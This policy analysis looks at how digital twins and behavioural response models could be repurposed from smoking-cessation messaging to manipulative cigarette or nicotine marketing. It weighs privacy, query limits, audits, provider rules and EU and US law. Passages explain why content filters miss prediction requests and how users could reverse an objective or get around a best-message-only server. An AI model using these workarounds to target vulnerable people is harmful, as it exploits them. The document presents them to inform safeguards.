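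Suppose a server reports only average ratings on a five-point scale. A group of 20 smokers that includes Ana has an average of 3.40, and the same group without her has an average of 3.316. These averages reveal Ana's rating, because multiplying them by 20 and 19 gives totals of 68 and 63, a difference of 5. A standard way of adding noise, with ε = 1 for each average, would give this calculation a typical error of about 8 points, which is too large to reveal her rating.

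For an average over 1,000 smokers, the same method adds a typical error of only 0.006 points. The noise hides Ana but barely affects the ranking of messages, whether a seller or a clinic uses it. Small health studies suffer more. In a group of 20 pregnant smokers, the typical error would be 0.28 points, enough to hide many real differences between messages.

A response function trained with differential privacy has the same limitation. Suppose it learns from 10,000 smokers that heavily dependent people who have recently failed to quit respond strongly to discounts. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether Ana was one of the 10,000. But a cigarette company that knows from its records that she is heavily dependent and recently failed to quit can enter those facts and get a prediction for her, even if she never took part in the study. *Federated learning*, which trains a shared model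 while each person's data stay on their phone, doesn't prevent this either.

Researchers build these models to work on people who were not in the training data, and Qadri and colleagues tested theirs on such people. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on data from some participants and tested it on others. When the prompt included a new person's interview and survey answers, the model correctly predicted 75.2% of their answers to further survey questions. A version that used only demographic facts was correct for 62.2%, not much better than the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer.

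A behavioural model also works on people who were not in its training data, but it is not much use without a detailed profile of the person. Limiting who holds such profiles can therefore protect people who are not protected by keeping the training data private.

Digital twins made by prompting are a poor fit for differential privacy. A twin's answers should depend on one person's record, and differential privacy limits that dependence. Enough noise to hide the person's transcript would also stop the twin from answering like them.

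### Limits on queries

A clinic that keeps its model on a server can cap daily queries, which hinders large searches. Testing 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subpopulations, as Simile's clients hope to do, takes a million queries, or more than two and a half years at 1,000 a day. The same cap would make health researchers wait over five weeks to predict how all 301 smokers in Han and colleagues' study would rate all 124 messages, which takes 37,324 queries. But a seller testing five advertisements on 100 twins needs only 500 queries and could finish in a day.

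The server can also fix the list of outcomes, so that users of a twin that rates quitting messages cannot add a question about purchases. This prevents the simplest kind of repurposing, but users can still reverse the objective by sorting the ratings to find the least helpful message.

The server could return only the best message, without ratings. A user could still find the worst one by repeatedly submitting the list and deleting the winner until one message is left. With 20 messages, this takes 19 queries and would leave a suspicious pattern in a log.

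A log is useful only if it includes the messages and somebody reads it. Without the messages, a request for 500 ratings looks the same whether it comes from a clinic or a tobacco company. But full logging requires health researchers to show their unpublished messages to whoever runs the server. A fixed list of outcomes also stops researchers from checking for side effects its designers did not think of, such as shame.

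### Why filters miss a request for a prediction

Providers of language models use filters and training to stop their models from producing harmful text. These safeguards work best when the harm is visible in the request or the reply, as when someone asks for an advertisement for a fake cancer cure.

Neither the prompt for one of Han and colleagues' twins nor the reply contains anything harmful. If a seller replaced the message about quitting smoking with a cigarette advertisement, the prompt would contain a legal advertisement and a question about how someone would react to it.

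A filter might catch a message that is harmful in itself, such as an anti-vaccine post, but it would also block health departments that want to rebut such posts. The harm comes from what the user does with the model's output, perhaps in a spreadsheet that the provider never sees.

A provider could instead look for patterns across many queries, such as thousands of cigarette advertisements scored against profiles of people who have just quit. This is more promising, but it means monitoring customers' work, and a hospital's queries may contain patients' data.

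### Audits and review boards

An independent auditor can examine how a sender uses the predictions. The auditor should first check the objective by reading the code that chooses messages, to see which outcome it raises and how it weights that outcome. The auditor should also test the results, because a company may call its objective "engagement" when the code rewards sales.

In the example of Ana and Ben, reversing the objective lowered the share of smokers who called a quitline to 15.3%, compared with 16.5% when everyone received the same framing. An auditor could detect this by having the company send that single framing to a random group and comparing the group's call rate with everyone else's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 14,600 smokers. A national pharmacy chain could reach that many, but a small clinic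 could not, so the clinic's auditor would have to rely mostly on inspecting the code.

The auditor should also compare the people who received a message with those who could have received it. If people who quit smoking in the last month make up 3% of a company's customers but 12% of those who receive its cigarette offers, they are over-represented by a factor of four, whether or not anyone intended it. To check this, the auditor needs to know who has recently quit, which is also what a company would need to know to exploit them. The auditor could not answer either question using CVS's published checks, which mostly concern accuracy.

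University review boards examine a project before it begins, but they concentrate on its participants. The University of Maryland's board approved the PHORECAST survey under an exemption category. Under American federal research rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's knowledge among its risks. A board can therefore require strong protection for the 301 smokers who rate messages without considering the million people who might later receive an advertisement chosen using those ratings.

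Review boards could ask who else might want to use a model later, which would take little time. A full review of every possible misuse would delay health research. Many companies, however, do not have to consult a board.

### What model providers forbid

Companies that offer language models also set rules for their customers. The table lists the rules most closely related to targeted persuasion, taken from versions published in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise these rules often, so the ones that apply in December 2026 may differ.

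| Policy | On manipulation and deception | On targeting and personal data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No manipulating or deceiving people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities | No political campaigning, and no classifying of individuals by social behaviour or personal traits |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No deceptive or disruptive interference in democratic processes | No voter or campaign targeting |
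| Google, December 2024 | No fraud or deception, including misleading claims about harmful health practices | No use of personal data without legally required consent |
| Meta, for Llama 3.2 (2024) | No intentional deception | No inferring of health or other sensitive information without the legal right to do so |

These rules are hard to apply to a genuine cigarette discount timed to a smoker's craving. OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits best. The bans on deception do not apply because the offer is true, so under Google's and Meta's rules much would depend on whether the company had the right to use the smoker's data. Anthropic's rule on targeting concerns voters rather than shoppers. OpenAI's rule on classifying individuals is so broad that, read literally, it might also cover a clinic's digital twins.

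The companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

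Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A threshold gives a company a reason to measure a model's ability to manipulate people before releasing it, whereas OpenAI's approach relies more on catching misuse afterwards.

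DeepMind's threshold concerns changes that happen over the course of people's interactions with the model. A model that only predicts which of 100 advertisements Ana would like best never interacts with her, so it could be very useful to a manipulative seller and still fall far below the threshold.

### Open release or restriction

Providers can enforce their rules and filters only on their own servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers faces no filter, query limit or log, and open-weight models are already good enough for much of this work. In Park and colleagues' study, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B predicted 69.0% of answers before fine-tuning, and the commercial model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72.8% with the same interviews and survey answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions raised Qwen's accuracy to the 75.2%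 mentioned above.

A marketer may not need a language model. Park and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on demographic facts and survey answers, and these scored 72.6%. All these figures are for predicting survey answers, and reactions to advertisements may be harder to predict. But they suggest that denying marketers the best commercial models would do little to hinder those with good data.

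Open-weight models can also supply the simulated audience for a write-and-score loop. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could imitate listeners with specified biases from instructions alone, while small ones often failed. Training reduced the small models' errors in simulating the listeners' beliefs by 26.5%, even with degrees of bias absent from their training. Cheng and colleagues intend such simulations for safety tests as well as training.

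One argument for open release is that it lets outsiders check claims. Because Twin-2K-500 is public, researchers outside the companies that sell digital twins can measure how accurate such twins are. Han and colleagues' open data and code should also make it easier for others to add the missing comparison with each smoker's most common rating. Health departments and content moderators can also use open models to predict which harmful posts will do the most damage, without paying for a commercial service or sending it sensitive material.

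Nobody can recall a public dataset once others have copied it, and the participants bear much of the risk. A large advertiser may gain more from the dataset than a clinic does, because it can combine the data with its own purchase records. But restricting access does not affect what companies such as CVS can do with data they already hold, and it could leave them with better models than the researchers who might check on them.

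The best policy is probably to set separate controls for each part of a model. Outsiders need the code, the message texts and the group results to check a study, and these add little to what a large advertiser can already do. Detailed profiles of individuals should have the strictest limits, especially if they include health or purchase data, because they are what someone with a capable open-weight model still lacks.

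Deciding whether to release fine-tuned weights is harder, because a model trained on interviews may reproduce parts of them. Differential privacy can reduce that risk, but it would not stop anyone from using the model to sell cigarettes. Researchers can check predictions about individuals without receiving the profiles. Park and colleagues suggest that a server could test new models on the participants' data and report only the models' accuracy.

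## What the law allows and forbids

Clinics and universities can enforce their controls only on people who deal with them. The law also binds everyone else, but it mostly regulates personal data and sales practices, and lawmakers did not write it with response functions in mind.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work. A clinic trains a response function on its patients' records, including Ana's, to choose the advice most likely to help each smoker quit. The clinic's marketing team wants to use the model to sell private health checks. A company that makes nicotine pouches, which people hold under the lip, offers to buy the model. Then a political campaign asks for it to learn which smokers will respond to messages against a tobacco tax.

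Much depends on whether the clinic hands over Ana's record, which includes her cravings and failed attempts to quit, or only the trained model, which can make predictions about anyone.

### Purpose limitation and health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes a rule called purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that the rule requires an organisation to specify an explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects personal data, and forbids it from later using the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

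A new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists five things to consider:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonyms

The marketing team has the best case, because Ana is already a patient and a health check has some link to quitting. But patients tell a clinic about their failures to get treatment, and few would expect its sales staff to study those failures. The pouch company has no relationship with Ana, and its product could keep her dependent on nicotine. Pseudonyms don't protect her when the campaign's aim is to send her an offer, which has nothing to do with her treatment.

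*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) argues that the test is weak in practice because organisations judge compatibility themselves, by rather vague criteria, and can skip the test if the person consents. Retailers face the same question about their own records. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz) notes that companies rarely collect purchase histories or loyalty data explicitly to train models, but often want to reuse them for predictions.

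The GDPR has a stricter rule for health data, which forbids any use unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover medical care but not marketing, so the clinic would in practice need Ana's explicit consent, whatever the result of the compatibility test. Using only the harmless-looking parts of her record may not avoid this rule. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, cites a court ruling that the stricter rule covers a whole dataset if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection.

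Health data is also a broad category. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine, even one sold without a prescription, is health data. In countries where only pharmacies sell nicotine patches, an order for patches would probably count.

Even if Ana has agreed to marketing, she can object to it at any time. The clinic must then stop using her data for direct marketing, including any profiling related to it, and it cannot argue that its commercial interests outweigh her wishes. But the clinic can still use the model on other patients who have agreed, and the model will still reflect what it learned from her record.

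### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of a model regardless of the data behind it. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques or exploit certain vulnerabilities. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A use breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets every element of the definition. The table shows how the elements, as the European Commission interprets them in its 2025 guidelines, apply to a genuine discount on pouches that the company sends Ana when its model predicts she will have a craving.

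| Element | The Commission's interpretation | The pouch discount |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Includes exploiting psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence, even if the system learned to do so without anyone intending it | The offer is true, but its timing may count |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Intent is not necessary, but ordinary persuasion is not enough | Depends on how far the craving clouds Ana's judgement |
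| A decision that the person would not otherwise have made | Requires a plausible causal link | Hard to show for Ana alone |
| Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time | Likely if Ana had given up nicotine, less clear if she still smokes |

Causation is hard to prove because nobody can observe one person's uplift, but the ban also covers the distortion of a group's behaviour. If the company had sent its discount to a random half of its customers, a regulator could estimate from the results how many extra people bought pouches. Without such an experiment, the regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the company's forecasts.

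Because the AI Act's prohibition requires significant harm, whether it covers an offer also depends on who receives it. Pouches produce no smoke and are much less dangerous than cigarettes, so a smoker who switches completely may benefit, but someone who quit nicotine last month and starts using pouches is worse off. The Act probably also allows the clinic to exaggerate the danger of Ana's next cigarette, because quitting is not a significant harm, even though the warning deceives her. Many philosophers would still call the warning manipulation.

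The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines include temporary unemployment and heavy debt but exclude loneliness, because anyone can experience it. A company that used its model to sell pouches to teenagers or people in debt would be at greater legal risk than one that exploited an ordinary craving. A lawyer could argue that a severe addiction is a disability, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

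Neither ban poses much risk to the marketing team. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws are not manipulative in themselves.

The Act has a separate category for the campaign, classifying systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027 in a package of simplification measures that Parliament approved in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the package keeps the law's main provisions.

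### Limits on targeted advertisements

If the pouch company advertises on a social network, the Digital Services Act also applies. Platforms may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, even with their explicit consent. Platforms also may not use profiling to target advertisements at anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor.

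These limits apply only to online platforms, and the smallest platforms are exempt. The company can still send offers through its own app, subject to the GDPR, or advertise beside articles about smoking without using anyone's profile. Some countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, ban the sale of pouches.

The campaign faces the strictest rules. Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has allowed advertisers to use personal data to target people online only if they meet three conditions. The organisation responsible for the targeting must have collected the data directly from the person, the person must have explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data.

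The campaign cannot use the clinic's records, because it did not collect them itself. Ana's consent to the transfer would not change this, and profiling based on her health would still be illegal. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation. The campaign can still use a model to find the message with the best average effect and show it to everyone. Parties may also use personal data to write to their own members and subscribers about their political activities, because the targeting rules do not cover these messages.

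### The Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fairness Act

Two EU reforms could change these rules, and one has already done so in part. The Digital Omnibus is a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act among the laws the package would amend. The changes to the AI Act include postponing the high-risk duties that would apply to the campaign. The changes to the GDPR were still proposals in December 2026.

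The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal just because someone could identify a person from it. The pouch company might then have argued that records without names were not personal data in its hands. National governments rejected this change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October.

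The governments do want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, explains that companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of consent, though people could object. White adds that the Council's position includes safeguards meant to allow sensitive data to be used in training. This would help clinics and retailers build models, but it would not permit the pouch company to use Ana's health data to send her an offer.

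Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position. Rudl expected this in February 2027. But on 7 December, the business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. *Making your online experience fairer* (European Commission, 2026) presents the proposal as part of stronger consumer protection. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which already bans misleading and aggressive selling. Commission guidance from 2021 suggests that the directive can cover personalised exploitation, such as targeting a teenager when data show they are in a vulnerable mood.

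*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the proposal, which would forbid all traders, not only platforms, from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban on advertisements based on sensitive profiling would also extend beyond platforms, so it could cover offers in the pouch company's own app. For some infringements across several countries, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

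The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader measure, a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves it out. Another article might partly fill the gap, because its test for vulnerable consumers includes any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which might cover a severe craving.

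*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sees significant advances in the proposal but questions its scope and coherence. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes the new bans but argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. That would be a particular weakness here, since Ana cannot see why an offer reached her during a craving. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

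### Whether a trained model is still personal data

The clinic might try to avoid the GDPR by selling the model without the records. Veale, Binns and Edwards noted in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) that companies were already trading or renting out trained models to pass on the value of data with fewer legal restrictions. They also warned that a model can leak the data it was trained on, in which case data protection law might apply to the model itself.

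A digital twin of Ana is clearly not anonymous, because its prompt contains her record. The EDPB also rules out anonymity for any model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. The clinic's response function is harder to classify because its purpose is to make predictions about new patients. Regulators must decide such cases one by one. The model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could obtain training participants' data from it, by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

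If the clinic trained the model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the pouch company should appropriately check how the clinic developed it before using it. If the clinic has instead made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

The GDPR applies again when the company enters a customer's data to get a prediction, but the clinic's promise to its patients no longer restricts what the prediction is used for. So when the clinic uses methods such as differential privacy to better protect its patients' identities, it also gains more legal freedom to sell what it learned from them.

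### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by attaching a purpose to the model itself. In their main example, psychiatric patients give voice recordings to a university hospital, which trains a model to detect depression and anxiety. The hospital then sells the anonymous model to an insurer, which uses it on people who phone to apply for a policy. The GDPR covers those predictions and would normally require consent, but applicants who refuse may not get insurance.

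Under the proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. The same limit would apply to an anonymous dataset, so anyone training a new model on it would have to find out why the data was collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank's sharing of anonymised data with insurers as evidence that the risk is real. In Ana's case, the clinic could not sell its model to the pouch company or the campaign, or let its own marketing team use it.

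Their argument goes beyond the patients' privacy. Patients may stop volunteering for research if companies can reuse the results against other people. The model's owner can also infer private facts about almost anyone, including people who had no say in whether the patients took part. A rule based on individual rights cannot deal with this well, because the person who needs protection is not the person who gave the data.

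Before training or reusing a model, a developer would have to assess how others might misuse it. If the assessment found a high-risk use, the developer would register the model in a public database. A regulator would decide whether the developer could release the model openly or should keep it on a server and give access only for suitable purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this would help open research, because developers could publish models without permitting every use.

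One objection is that a purpose can be too broad or too narrow. "Medical care", one of the proposed examples, might still allow the clinic to frighten Ana with an exaggerated warning. "Giving up cigarettes" might prevent a useful study of vaping. The rule would also stop harmless transfers. A supermarket that trained a model to sell groceries could not lend it to a health agency to promote vegetables unless the law made an exception.

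With digital twins, there is no single original purpose to enforce, because developers train the underlying language models on huge collections of text written for countless purposes. It makes more sense to restrict the use of each person's transcript, which the GDPR already covers.

A pouch company could also pay a panel of smokers for market research and use the results to train its own model. The proposal would allow the company to use that model for marketing, since that was the purpose from the start. The proposal would therefore stop sellers from taking advantage of patients' trust, but not from building the same tool themselves.

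### Health privacy in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the legal limits on using personal data depend largely on who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most clinics and pharmacies, and companies that handle patient data for them. Its privacy rule requires a clinic to get a patient's written authorisation before using her record for marketing.

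The rule's definition of marketing is much narrower than the usual one. A clinic may use records to tell patients about its own health services, as long as no outside company pays it to do so. The marketing team could therefore use the model to sell Ana a health check without asking her, but in the EU it would need her explicit consent.

A separate exception lets a pharmacy remind a patient to refill a medicine she currently takes. The manufacturer may pay for the message if the payment is reasonably related to the cost of sending it. Government guidance limits this cost to labour, supplies and postage, and allows reminders about prescriptions that lapsed within the past 90 days. The pharmacy's profit from the sale does not count as a payment. The exception does not restrict how a company such as CVS chooses the wording, so a reminder chosen because it alarms an anxious patient could still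 qualify.

The clinic would need Ana's authorisation to sell her record to the pouch company, and the form would have to disclose that the clinic was being paid. But HIPAA does not protect data that no longer identify patients. A clinic can de-identify its data under HIPAA by removing 18 kinds of identifier, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. It could then train a model on the data and sell the model to the pouch company or the campaign without asking any patient.

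### Health apps, the FTC and state laws

HIPAA usually does not cover a quit-smoking app that a smoker downloads herself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the app's maker for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 the FTC accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others despite promising not to. GoodRx had uploaded lists of people who had bought particular medicines to target them with advertisements. It agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

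BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed that year to pay $7.8 million over similar allegations. According to the FTC, it told Facebook which users had previously been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and advertise the service to them. Those people had given BetterHelp no information, but the case rested largely on its broken promises to its own users, so it does not establish that a company needs permission from everyone who resembles its customers.

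The FTC can sometimes order a company to destroy a model as well as the data used to build it. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its app for children had collected illegally and destroy any algorithms derived from it. This is a stronger remedy than a fine, because the company loses the data and algorithms it gained. But the FTC must first show that the company broke the law, and a company that openly obtained consent for marketing may not have.

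Washington's My Health My Data Act covers many of the companies that HIPAA misses. Since 2024, most businesses have needed consent to collect or share a consumer's health data for anything beyond the service she requested. To sell the data, they need a separate signed authorisation that expires after a year. The law also bans using a virtual boundary around a health facility to track visitors or send them health-related messages or advertisements. Both consumers and the state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

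The Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. If the pouch company used Ben's grocery purchases to predict that he was trying to quit smoking, the prediction could count as health data. The Act therefore protects more than what people tell a clinic, and is unusually well suited to regulating individual behavioural models.

Maryland's privacy law, which has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026, bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data, even with consent. California has a form of purpose limitation. In 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of giving advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. The attorney general argued that readers would not expect this use of their data. Both states' laws exempt patient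 records that HIPAA covers.

### Advertising as protected speech

American laws against targeted persuasion must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects truthful advertising of legal products but not misleading advertising. Courts usually ask whether the government has a substantial interest, and whether the restriction directly advances that interest and is no broader than necessary. Advertising the genuine pouch discount to Ana is protected, at least if she is an adult.

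In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on the use of prescription records. Pharmacies had been selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used these to tailor their sales pitches. The law barred the companies from using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let researchers and others use them. The Court objected that the law singled out particular speakers and a particular kind of message.

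An American version of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal could fail for the same reason if it let clinics but not marketers use a model. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case had it restricted the data more generally, with only a few exceptions. Broad consent rules such as Washington's may therefore be safer than bans aimed at advertisers.

Political messages have even stronger protection. Federal law has no equivalent to the EU's limits on political targeting, and most state privacy laws regulate businesses rather than campaigns. HIPAA still prevents the clinic from giving Ana's record to a campaign without her authorisation, but it does not prevent the clinic from giving the campaign an anonymous model.

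### Twins of consenting people, used on strangers

Companies can avoid many of these rules by building twins only of people who agree to it. Suppose the pouch company pays 10,000 smokers to be interviewed, with clear consent to commercial use. It finds the twin most similar to Ben, who was not on the panel, tests 50 advertisements on it and sends him the one that performed best.

The panel's consent does not cover Ben. In the EU, the company needs its own legal basis for using his profile, and its prediction about him is also personal data. If the prediction reveals something about his health, the company needs his explicit consent. He can also object to direct marketing, but only if he knows that the company is profiling him. In most of the United States, the company may need no permission if it uses ordinary purchase data, although Washington's rule on inferred health data is an exception.

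If the company never uses Ben's data, privacy law has little to regulate. The company could use the twins to predict which advertisement works best on men in their thirties, then run it in a magazine those men read. Current models are also best at this kind of group-level prediction.

The table lists the main rules for each transfer. "DPAs" are Europe's data protection authorities, and "HHS" is the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA.

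| Transfer | EU rules and enforcers | US rules and enforcers | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records and model to the clinic's marketing team | Explicit consent and right to object under the GDPR (DPAs) | HIPAA, with exceptions for the clinic's own services and refill reminders (HHS) | In the US, most marketing of the clinic's own health services |
| Patients' records to the pouch company | GDPR (DPAs); Digital Services Act on platforms (Commission and national regulators) | HIPAA authorisation for a clinic (HHS); FTC and state laws for an app (FTC, attorneys general, and consumers in Washington) | Sales with valid consent, except where a law such as Maryland's bans them |
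| Anonymous model to the pouch company | AI Act's bans (national regulators); consumer law (national regulators); GDPR when the company enters a customer's data (DPAs) | FTC if the clinic or company deceives people; state laws on inferred health data | The sale itself, and truthful offers that cause no provable significant harm |
| Patients' records or model to the campaign | GDPR and political advertising rules (DPAs); AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | HIPAA for records only (HHS) | Messages chosen for their average effect; in the US, most political targeting |
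| Twins of a consenting panel, used on strangers | GDPR for the stranger's profile and prediction (DPAs); AI Act's bans (national regulators) | Washington's rule on inferred health data (attorney general and consumers); FTC if there is deception | Group-level advertising without personal data; in most US states, predictions from ordinary purchases |
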